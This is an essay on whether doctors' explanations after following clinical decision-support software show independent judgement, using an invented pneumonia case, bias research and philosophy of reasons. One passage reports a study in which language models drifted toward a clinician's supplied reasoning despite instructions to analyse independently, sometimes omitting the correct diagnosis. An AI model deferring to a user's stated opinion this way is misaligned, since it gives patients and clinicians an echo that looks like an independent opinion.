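# Whether clinicians' explanations after following an algorithm show independent clinical judgement

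## Following an algorithm and being asked why

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, a flag, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular patient. Simple forms, such as drug interaction warnings, have been in hospitals for decades. Newer systems use machine learning to read X-rays, estimate the chance of a disease or answer typed questions in prose. The clinician who acts on the output still makes the decision, and may have to explain it in the medical record or to the patient, a medical board or a court.

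Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor would put the chance of pneumonia at 30% based on the examination, blood tests and chest X-ray alone. At 30%, the doctor would look for another cause before prescribing anything. The hospital's software puts the chance at 80%. The doctor settles on 70% and prescribes antibiotics. Later someone asks why, and the doctor cites the patient's fever, the white cell count and a shadow on the X-ray.

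The findings in that answer are in the record, and they do count in favour of pneumonia. But all of them, including the fever, were already there when the doctor's estimate was 30%, so their presence alone doesn't explain the 40-point rise after the software was involved.

Perhaps the doctor saw the figure of 80% and looked at the X-ray again, and a smudge that had seemed to be nothing now looked like a convincing shadow. Or perhaps the doctor saw the 80%, accepted pneumonia as the answer, and searched the chart for findings that fit. The explanation would be word for word the same in both cases. Does it show that the doctor assessed the patient, or only that the doctor could find support for an answer already on the screen?

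The 30% is known only because this case is invented. On an ordinary shift, nobody records what the doctor would have thought without the software, so the people who hear the explanation have to judge it without that number. Learning whether the patient really had pneumonia wouldn't help them much, because the diagnosis could be right or wrong whether the doctor assessed the patient carefully or copied the software.

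Clinicians can also easily find supporting evidence. Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, reviewed the records of 1,385 adults whom junior doctors at a German university hospital had diagnosed with pneumonia on arrival. About half of them still had that diagnosis at discharge. Most of the others had a different lung disease, or a heart or kidney condition. The median white cell count was about 11,000 per microlitre in both groups. A temperature above 38 °C was only slightly more common in the patients with pneumonia (25.0%, against 18.2%). C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, separated the groups somewhat better, but even a statistical model that combined it with temperature explained very little of the difference between them.

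Those figures will understate how informative fever and white cell count are among all breathless patients, because doctors had already diagnosed pneumonia in every patient in the study. The discharge diagnosis may itself be wrong. The Hannover error rate is also high compared with Michigan, where *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (2024) found that 12.0% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia had been inappropriately diagnosed. But patients already diagnosed with pneumonia are the ones whose treatment a doctor has to explain, and among them, two of the three findings in the invented doctor's answer did little to distinguish a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

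### What the software puts in front of the doctor

The 80% in the case is a risk score. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on which of these programs the agency regulates as medical devices, includes the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Such a score may come without reasons. If the doctor later gives some, they came from the doctor, but that doesn't show when the doctor thought of them.

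Other programs mark an image. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports a survey in which doctors said whether they saw a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on a plain chest X-ray, then looked at the same film with the software's annotation on it. The researchers therefore had a record of each doctor's unaided answer, which is missing from the pneumonia case. Some pneumonia programs colour the parts of the X-ray that weighed most in the result, and *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* (2026), a review of the field, describes one that also estimates how uncertain its result is. A mark on an image directs the doctor's eye. It makes the result easier to check, because the doctor can look at the spot and disagree, but it also gives the doctor a finding to cite.

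A program may instead name a diagnosis or a treatment. The FDA's examples include software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to list possible diagnoses, or to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Another example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can answer a question about the patient in full sentences, with reasons. If the doctor in the invented case had typed in the patient's details, the reply might well have mentioned the fever, the white cells and the shadow, which is more or less the whole explanation the doctor later gave.

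Doctors now use such tools widely, though the headline figures include many uses besides diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's more often quoted figure of 81% includes physicians who weren't sure what their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI every day, but the survey comes from Doximity, which sells such tools.

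Records of actual use avoid the problems of asking people. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 analysis of about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, and according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the same study, they did so most in emergency medicine. The essay also notes that three of the study's authors come from OpenEvidence. A doctor asking outside their own field has less of a prior view, and perhaps no firm estimate for the software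 to displace, which makes the question about the 30% harder still. None of these figures measures how often the answer changed what a clinician did.

### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, including when it is wrong. The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where the clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. If the breathless patient has heart failure, prescribing antibiotics because of the software's 80% estimate is an error of commission. If the patient had pneumonia but the software showed nothing, a doctor who therefore never considered pneumonia would make an error of omission. Time pressure makes both errors more likely. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes the irony that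 hospitals often adopt AI to lighten clinicians' workload, but clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing its output less carefully.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first figure or idea encountered, even after more information arrives. It isn't specific to machines, and the anchor can be either the doctor's own estimate or the algorithm's score. A doctor who had settled on 30% before looking at the screen might adjust too little after seeing the score. A doctor who saw the algorithm's 80% first might adjust downwards but stop too early, perhaps at 70%. The final figure alone doesn't show which of these happened, so it matters a great deal whether the doctor saw the evidence or the score first.

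Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Suppose the patient also has swollen ankles, which point towards heart failure. Once pneumonia is the working diagnosis, the fever seems important and the ankles seem incidental, so only the fever gets into the explanation. The bias also affects what people check. In an interview for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study in HIV care, one clinician described opening the software's explanation of a risk score if the score clashed with their own impression of the patient, but doubted they would bother if the two agreed. This is understandable in a short appointment, but it means that errors shared by the clinician and the software will tend to go unnoticed.

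In that interview, the clinician was trying to confirm their own belief. In the pneumonia case, the belief may have come from the software, and the biases can then work together. The doctor anchors on 80%, accepts it with little checking, and then notices mainly what agrees with it. When asked for reasons, the doctor can list true findings and quite possibly feels sincerely that they weighed them.

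Moving towards the software's estimate can be good judgement rather than bias. If the program is right about pneumonia much more often than the doctor is, moving 40 of the 50 points towards it is more sensible than not moving. Some physicians think medicine in general is close to that point. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on a *JAMA* opinion piece in which physicians argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at several tasks, including diagnosis. The American Medical Association disagrees that this makes doctors replaceable. But even on the most favourable view of the software, the invented doctor's answer is odd because it doesn't mention the program. A reliable program's estimate of 80% may have been the best reason for going from 30% to 70%.

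### Who asks for the explanation

The patient is usually the first to ask, and wants to know what is wrong, why antibiotics are the right treatment, and whether to agree to them. Many patients also want to know where the advice came from. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tells them about using AI in their care. An explanation that cites fever, white cells and a shadow may satisfy a patient who wants a reason for the treatment, but it won't satisfy one who takes it to mean that the doctor worked out the diagnosis.

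The medical record is for the next clinician, who takes over at the end of the shift and needs to know what the first doctor found, what the working diagnosis is and what would change it. Accurate findings matter most to that reader. It can also matter whether the doctor thought of pneumonia before or after looking at the screen, because a colleague who reads "pneumonia" as one doctor's opinion and the software's 80% as a second, separate opinion will be more confident than the evidence warrants. AI may also have written the note. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. AHRQ warns that clinicians who leave their notes to such tools may remember less about the patient, because people remember better what they have put into words themselves. A doctor who has to explain the antibiotics a year later may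 have to rely mainly on the note.

Medical boards, which license doctors and can discipline them, want to know whether a doctor practises competently. They may demand a rationale for following or rejecting the software, and it matters a good deal to them whether any thinking lay behind the doctor's findings. Software regulators also have an interest in independent judgement. US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. According to the FDA, one condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA does not think software for urgent, critical decisions can meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The exemption does not require that a clinician actually checked a recommendation, and the clinician's explanation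 afterwards is often the only evidence of whether they did.

A court reviews the case last, after something has gone wrong, to decide whether the care met the legal standard for a competent doctor. By then everyone knows how the patient fared, and the doctor has a strong interest in seeming to have been thorough. Owens notes that the question of who should pay for an error that began in the software remains largely unaddressed. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) discusses a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who argue that answering for the decision will remain part of a doctor's job however accurate AI becomes. They add that this ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A board or a court that accepts this condition needs a way to tell whether the doctor met it, and it mostly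 has the doctor's word to go on.

### The doctor's explanation and the software's own

Much of the writing on explanation in medical AI is about how to explain the software, rather than how clinicians explain their decisions. Many of these programs are "black boxes", meaning that even their designers can't follow how a given X-ray led to a given score. Developers therefore add a second layer that produces an explanation afterwards, such as a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most, or a list showing how much each item of data pushed the score up or down. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out the standard complaint that such explanations only approximate what the program did. One critic it discusses, Cynthia Rudin, argues that this is unavoidable, because an explanation that captured the program's computation completely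 would be the program itself. Other critics call these explanations rationalisations.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process that led to their judgement, and that people rely on them anyway. This has some force as a defence of heat maps, because a heat map can help a doctor catch a mistake even if it doesn't accurately show how the program works. But if they are right, a doctor's explanation will often be a poor guide to how the doctor reached the decision.

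The software's explanation is about why the score came out at 80%, while the doctor's is about why this patient got antibiotics. Even a perfect account of the score would not show whether the doctor had examined the evidence or just read the number. From here on, "explanation" on its own means the doctor's.

In practice, the software's rationale can become the clinician's explanation. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), an interview study, 9 of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with its rationale, and they thought the rationale could also help them explain the decision to the patient. This isn't dishonest, and the patient may be better informed as a result. But if the software in the pneumonia case had laid a coloured patch over the lower right lung, and the doctor then wrote "shadow, lower right", the note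 might record either what the doctor saw on the film or where the patch was.

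## What counts as an independent judgement

A medical board that asks whether a doctor judged the breathless patient independently could mean any of four things: whether the doctor reached the diagnosis before seeing the score, whether the doctor would have reached it without the software, whether the diagnosis rested on findings that hadn't come through the software, or whether the doctor would have rejected a wrong score. The same doctor can truthfully answer yes to one of these and no to another.

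### Four meanings of independence

In the simplest sense, a judgement is independent if the doctor formed it before seeing the algorithm's answer. In the pneumonia case, the 30% meets this test but the 70% doesn't. So the doctor judged the patient independently, but based the treatment on a different judgement.

In the counterfactual sense, a judgement is independent if the doctor would have reached the same conclusion without the algorithm. Descriptions of automation bias often rely on this sense. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, an essay on software that classifies bone marrow cells, Gitau (2026) describes the bias partly as deferring when independent judgement would have led to "a different and correct conclusion".

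Nobody can observe what a doctor would have concluded without the algorithm, and colleagues' decisions may be a poor guide to it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, and the physicians working without AI chose an average of 7.7 different ones between them.

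The counterfactual test is too easy to pass when the diagnosis is obvious. Suppose a patient has a high fever and a cough, and a whole lobe of one lung is white on the X-ray. Almost any doctor would diagnose pneumonia. A doctor who copies the software's answer without looking at the X-ray still passes the test, because they would have made the same diagnosis unaided.

Evidential independence means that the conclusion rests on findings that reached the doctor without passing through the algorithm. A doctor can have this and still fail the counterfactual test. If the 80% prompts the doctor to do a lung ultrasound, and the ultrasound shows pneumonia, the finding is the doctor's own, but nobody would have looked for it without the software. A doctor can also lack evidential independence despite settling on a diagnosis before seeing any score. If the doctor had already read an AI-written summary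 of the chart, and the summary left out the swollen ankles, the software had shaped the evidence behind the diagnosis.

The remaining meaning of independence is critical review, where the doctor checks the algorithm's answer in a way that would have led them to reject it if it were wrong. A judgement can meet this standard and still fail the timing and counterfactual tests, because the doctor may see the score first and be swayed by it.

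The sepsis experiment gives some evidence that this happens. When physicians saw a single treatment recommended by AI, they chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% of unaided ones, so the advice clearly changed what some of them did. But they didn't simply obey it. A panel of five experts had rated every option, and the physicians who saw the advice made a top-rated choice 56.3% of the time, while always following the AI would have produced one only 31.8% of the time. Unaided, they made a top-rated choice 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% could be chance. When the advice was poor, they did much better if they chose a plan close to it than one further away. Often they kept the recommended fluids and changed the drugs. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

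However, the physicians' checking was inconsistent, as their shift towards the exact recommendation wasn't clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. These group patterns also can't show whether a particular physician had reviewed the advice or just compromised between it and their own initial judgement.

### What a doctor's agreement adds

Independence matters a great deal to anyone who wants to combine opinions, such as the clinician who takes over at the end of the shift. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how lay people can choose between experts who disagree, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement gives no extra reason to believe the guru. Goldman shows that this is also true of followers who sometimes dissent, provided they are just as likely to go along when the guru is wrong as when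 the guru is right. Applied to the pneumonia case, the doctor's agreement adds evidence only if

P(doctor agrees | software indicates pneumonia, patient has it) > P(doctor agrees | software indicates pneumonia, patient doesn't have it)

Suppose the software gives a patient an 80% chance of pneumonia and that figure is accurate, so the odds are 4 to 1. If the doctor accepts 90% of the software's correct pneumonia diagnoses and 90% of its incorrect ones, the doctor's agreement leaves the odds unchanged. If the doctor still accepts 90% of the correct diagnoses but only 45% of the incorrect ones, agreement doubles the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

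Goldman describes two ways for a second opinion to meet this condition. It can be formed without relying on the first opinion, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event separately. Or it can be formed by critically assessing the first opinion, as when someone listens to the reasons, thinks of objections and finds that they fail. For a doctor using software, these correspond to evidential independence and critical review. Making a judgement before seeing the software's score is useful mainly as a safeguard, since a doctor who hasn't seen the score can't be copying it.

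*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes the principle that agreement without independence adds nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copied answer could be informative if, for example, the doctor chose carefully which software to copy. But then the agreement is evidence that the software is good, and a colleague who already trusts the software learns very little from it about this patient.

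Independence can also be valuable when it makes no individual's opinion more accurate. Dellsén proves in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they have influenced each other's opinions less directly. Influence through evidence doesn't count as direct. A doctor who changes their mind because a colleague points out swollen ankles is still judging for themselves, but not if they change it because the colleague said "heart failure". In Dellsén's example, a doctor asked for a second opinion sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and reports only what the symptoms and test results suggest. Similarly, the doctor in the pneumonia case could believe the probability is 70% and still tell a colleague 30%, if the colleague already had the software's 80% and wanted a separate opinion.

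An AI model's judgement can also depend on the clinician's. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. The models' answers became more like the clinician's, even with instructions to do their own analysis. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

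Some of that was improvement, because those lists contained the right diagnosis. But when the researchers supplied a list without it, the models included the right diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an old model by then, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting showed none. If a doctor types "probably pneumonia" into a chatbot and it answers pneumonia, it may be repeating the doctor's own opinion.

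### Four versions of the pneumonia case

Four doctors might each see the breathless patient and the score of 80%, then prescribe antibiotics. When asked why, all four might cite the fever, the white cell count and the shadow on the X-ray.

Unlike the doctor in the original case, one doctor had put the chance of pneumonia at 78% before opening the software, and would have prescribed antibiotics anyway. That judgement rested on the doctor's own reading of the film. But the doctor then glanced at the score, saw that it agreed and moved on. If the patient actually has heart failure, the doctor and the software are both wrong, and their agreement makes the doctor less likely to look again.

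Another doctor was undecided, with an initial estimate of 30%. After seeing the software's score of 80%, the doctor rechecked the X-ray to see whether heart failure could explain both the shadow and the ankles, and concluded that it couldn't. If heart failure could have explained both, the doctor would have set the score aside. Without the software, the doctor would have kept looking for another cause, so the conclusion fails the counterfactual test. It is only partly independent as evidence, because someone who expects a shadow is more likely to see one.

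A third doctor also started at 30%, but accepted the algorithm's 80% immediately and then searched the chart for support. Nothing in the chart would have changed the diagnosis, because if the patient had had no fever, the doctor would have cited the cough instead.

The last doctor accepted the program's score without forming a separate view, knowing that the hospital had tested the program on its own emergency patients and found it more accurate than the staff. The doctor mentioned none of this in the explanation.

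| Version of the case | Formed before the score? | Same conclusion without it? | Based on the doctor's own findings? | Would have rejected a wrong score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already decided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it disagreed with the doctor |
| Undecided, then checked | No | Probably not | Partly | Yes, if the film and ankles gave it away |
| Accepted, then looked for support | No | Probably not | No | No |
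| Accepted because the tool is validated | No | Unknown | No | Only if the tool seemed unsuited to the patient |

The term "independent judgement" is clearest when reserved for a conclusion that the doctor reached, or would have reached, from the clinical evidence without the algorithm's answer. By this definition, the doctor who had already decided made an independent judgement, while the doctor who went back to the film carried out a critical review instead. The review was quite possibly more useful to the patient, since it was the only check in the four versions meant to find errors by the software.

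### Weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard measure of how far advice moves people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the original pneumonia case, the weight is (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 40 / 50 = 0.8, so the doctor moved four fifths of the way to the software's figure. A weight of 0 means the person didn't change their estimate, and 1 means they adopted the advice exactly. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they went past it.

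Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used the measure with more than 1,100 online workers, who answered questions such as which city a photograph showed. The results suggested that people first decide whether to use advice at all and then how much to use, so an average weight can mislead. An average of 0.4 might mean that everyone moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that four people in ten copied it and the rest ignored it.

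The formula requires a first estimate, which is available on an ordinary shift only if the hospital has a procedure for recording it. The doctor who relied on the tool's validation may never have made one.

The measure also fails when the doctor and the software already agree. If the first estimate equals the advice, the fraction's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are merely close, small changes can produce extreme weights. With advice of 80%, a doctor who goes from 79% to 75% has a weight of −4. Vodrahalli and colleagues limited weights to between −5 and 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, left out cases where the first estimate and the advice were less than five units apart and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The average weight was then 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a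 human expert. These fixes are reasonable, but leaving out small gaps removes people who more or less agreed with the advice beforehand, which in a clinic would include doctors who had already decided.

The most serious limit is that a weight of 0.8 doesn't show why the doctor's estimate changed. The doctor who checked the film and the doctor who only looked for support both started at 30%, and if both finished at 70%, they have the same weight. A high weight isn't a sign of bad judgement either, because how far a doctor should move depends on how accurate the doctor and the software are, and how much of the same evidence they both used.

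Changing an answer too little after advice can also be a mistake. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a skin lesion, based on one image. Those who received advice labelled as AI changed their answer appreciably in only 29.7% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0%, but the advice was right 83.3% of the time, so they would have done better on this task by copying it. The sample was small, and a dermatologist with a real patient has much more information than an image provides. Still, radiologists seem to make a similar mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. They also neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own, so they treated its predictions as more independent than they were.

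### The Validation View and the Explanation View

A doctor can reasonably copy an algorithm's answer if doing so would sometimes make the doctor more accurate. Justified deference means following an algorithm because there is good evidence that it is reliable for this kind of case, without forming a separate view of the case. Philosophers disagree about what evidence is good enough.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two positions on black-box software. According to the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using the output if the software has passed safety and reliability tests like those required of drugs and medical devices. According to the Explanation View, a clinician is justified only if they also receive an explanation that lets them understand why the software produced that output. The doctor who trusted the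 validated pneumonia program without knowing how it reached 80% was therefore justified under the Validation View but not under the Explanation View.

The main argument for the Validation View is a comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because trials have shown that they work. Supporters also doubt that the available explanations help. A heat map shows which part of the X-ray mattered but not what about that part mattered, so the doctor is likely to assume that the program relied on whatever the doctor would have noticed. Holm replies that written explanations can narrow this gap. He adds that a simplified account can still explain something, as the ideal gas law explains the behaviour of real gases.

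A validation result also shows less than it may seem to. Gitau points out that a high accuracy figure shows agreement with a particular group of experts, averaged over a particular sample under particular conditions. A program that counts bone marrow cells well on average might fail on the abnormal cells most common in aggressive cancer, where the count matters most. A pneumonia program could do well overall but badly on patients who also have heart disease. But this objection only slightly weakens the comparison with drugs, because drug trials also report averages, and doctors still have to ask whether their patient resembles the people in the trial.

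Holm favours the Explanation View mainly because of decisions that doctor and patient make together. In an example he discusses, a black-box program recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. A surgeon who can say only that the program is usually right can't help her weigh the surgery against the alternatives. But Holm concedes that validated accuracy may be enough in some other cases, which narrows the dispute considerably. A course of antibiotics in an emergency department might be one of those cases, even if a double mastectomy isn't.

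There is a related dispute about what the doctor should do with their own reasons. One position, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls AI Preemptionism, is that a reliable program's verdict should replace them. If the program is more accurate than the doctor, the argument goes, then mixing in the doctor's opinion will only make the result worse. Lange rejects this, arguing that the verdict should be added to the doctor's reasons. On his account the doctor defers by default, but holds back in any of four situations:

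- the question lies outside the area in which the program has been tested;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or program disagrees;
- the doctor has evidence that the program plausibly didn't consider.

When none of these applies, the doctor defers, so in routine cases Lange's rule comes close to the view he rejects. The last condition keeps the two different. If the program used only the X-ray and blood tests, the swollen ankles are evidence it didn't use, and a doctor can't know about them without examining the patient. Lange also thinks that few current systems are reliable enough for this kind of deference, though well-tested imaging programs come close.

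Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, give a different reason for wanting explanations, which is that practitioners can use them to challenge the software's recommendations. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into it, learns of an overlooked genetic risk, and changes the plan. The doctor could equally have found that the ethnicity was irrelevant and rejected the advice.

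When the model is a black box, the same doctor has a dilemma. If the model is more accurate than doctors, sticking with the first plan means knowingly choosing what is probably the worse treatment. Switching means acting against their own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues mention a third possibility that they consider even less desirable, in which the doctor makes up a rationale for the recommendation and may deceive both the patient and themselves. The doctor who accepted the 80% and then searched the chart did something close to this.

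Lim and colleagues don't claim that transparency is necessary or that it always outweighs accuracy. They accept that transparency may be worth less in emergencies, when there is little time to examine the reasons for a model's output. Their argument covers only explanations that closely match how the model works, and such explanations may not be achievable for the most accurate models.

A faithful explanation lets a clinician review an algorithm's output critically, but the clinician may not read it. One HIV clinician doubted they would open the explanation of a score they agreed with.

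### Is judging the tool a clinical judgement?

The doctor who relied on validation could object that deciding when to trust a program is part of the job. Doctors have always relied on instruments they couldn't build or fully explain, and knowing when to distrust one takes clinical skill. A doctor who ignores an alarming potassium result because the blood sample was damaged is exercising judgement about a test, and most people would consider that part of practising medicine.

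Lange's four conditions help show the limits of this defence. A hospital committee could find out whether a program has a record of errors without knowing anything about the breathless patient. But someone has to know about the patient to tell whether the program was tested on this kind of case, or whether the ankles are evidence it didn't have. Trusting the program was a clinical judgement if the doctor asked those questions, but if the committee approved the program and the doctor just accepted every score, the doctor was following a policy, which may be a good one.

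A doctor who defers to an algorithm on the diagnosis still has to decide on treatment. Holm argues that no AI output, however accurate, can determine what to do by itself, because the decision also depends on what matters to the patient. An 80% chance of pneumonia doesn't determine whether to give antibiotics to someone who reacted badly to them last year, or to someone near the end of life who wants no more treatment. A doctor who accepted the 80% without question could still have judged independently whether to give them.

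The doctor's agreement is still not a second opinion on whether the patient has pneumonia. A doctor who trusts the program because it suits this kind of patient will usually agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so by Goldman's test the agreement adds little or nothing to the 80%. The doctor's honest explanation would be something like "the program is more accurate than I am for patients like this one, and I found nothing it would have missed". From that, the next clinician would know that there was only one opinion about the diagnosis.

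## Reporting reasons, justifying a decision and rationalising it

All four doctors in the pneumonia case gave the same explanation for the antibiotics, and none mentioned the software. "I prescribed them because of the fever, the white cell count and the shadow" could be a report of what led the doctor to prescribe. It could be a justification, which shows that the decision is well supported, whatever led to it. Or it could be a rationalisation, where the doctor presents reasons that could support the decision as what led to it, when something else did. People say "because" in all three cases, so we can't tell from the sentence alone which one it is.

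### Good reasons and the doctor's own reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for introducing it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If a journalist asked her why she introduced it, she could cite its effect on obesity without saying anything false about the tax, even though that was not her motivating reason.

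A report of how someone decided must give their motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones. The same fact can be both, as when a doctor sees a shadow, thinks of pneumonia and prescribes for it. But people can know of a good reason and not act on it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They might act on only one. Similarly, a doctor can know about the fever all along but prescribe because of the score.

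A reason can explain an action without being a reason the person acted on. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so his belief explains the killing. A program's score can influence a doctor in either way. If the doctor thinks "this program is usually right, so I'll treat", the score is a motivating reason and the doctor knows it. If the doctor's estimate drifts upwards because 80% was the first number on the screen, the score explains the decision, but the doctor may not know this.

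Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between discovery, or how someone came to an idea, and justification, or how well the evidence supports it. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, so its origin in a daydream doesn't count against it. By the same reasoning, whether a doctor thought of pneumonia or an algorithm suggested it shouldn't affect whether the diagnosis is justified.

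How the doctor reached the diagnosis doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia, but it matters when asking whether the doctor assessed the patient. The doctor who has just accepted the diagnosis may also be the only person to test it before the patient gets antibiotics, whereas many other chemists, who had no stake in Kekulé's daydream, tested his idea.

### Lying, confabulation and honest reconstruction

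A doctor who gives the wrong cause for a decision may be lying or confabulating. A doctor who knows that the score determined the decision but tells the medical board that the fever did is lying. Confabulation is sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons. The doctor whose estimate rose without their noticing could easily do this, and experiments have found plenty of confabulation outside medicine.

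Honest reconstruction is different again. A year later, a doctor who can't remember the patient might say, "Going by my note, I was probably relying on the X-ray." The doctor may be wrong, but presents the explanation as a guess.

A reconstruction can also be right about a reason that the person never consciously considered. The encyclopedia mentions Captain Sullenberger, who safely landed an airliner after its engines lost all thrust and later said he hadn't been thinking about the potential loss of life. If he had said he took care because there were people on board, few would have called that a rationalisation. An experienced doctor may likewise respond to how a patient is breathing and only later put that reason into words.

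Sincerity does little to distinguish a true account from a confabulated one. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) cites an older claim by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that even when people correctly report what caused their behaviour, they have usually inferred it rather than observed it. If that applies to doctors, one who relied on the shadow and one who only thinks so may both be inferring their reasons, with equal confidence.

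Working out one's reasons afterwards isn't a fault in itself. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, accept that people often believe something first and look for the grounds later. They call this rationalisation only when a factor that is poor evidence for a conclusion makes the person favour it and then biases their search for reasons. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that he is a fool, that his papers were wet last week and that everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen someone else get the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it.

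Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for spotting cases like hers. Without these justifications, would the person have stayed about as confident, either by finding others or by giving up on justifying the belief? And without the preference, would the person have found the justifications good enough? The answer to the second question is known in the original pneumonia case, because the doctor had the same findings before seeing the score and thought they supported only a 30% chance. For a real doctor, somebody would have to guess. They treat the questions as signs of rationalisation rather than a definition of it, partly because even a habitual rationaliser will sometimes hit on excellent reasons.

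A reliable program is a hard case for their account. They think a bias towards a conclusion is fine if there are good grounds for it. Someone who reads an ice cream manufacturers' study claiming that ice cream adds three years to life expectancy is right to look for a flaw, and to accept fairly weak evidence of one. A well-tested program's score of 80% for pneumonia is also good grounds for favouring that diagnosis. So by their definition, a doctor who trusts the score and then looks for a fever isn't rationalising.

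This seems right about the doctor's belief, which may be reasonable. But the doctor still attributes the decision to the fever when it was based on the score. A patient or a board that hears this explanation will be wrong about how the doctor decided, however good the program is.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about doctors' explanations could argue like this:

1. The software's recommendation caused the decision.
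2. The findings that the doctor cites did not cause it.
3. The explanation presents those findings as the cause.
4. Therefore, the explanation is no sign that the doctor exercised judgement.

All three premises are true of the doctor who accepted the 80% and then searched the chart for support, but each can be false of other doctors who follow the software.

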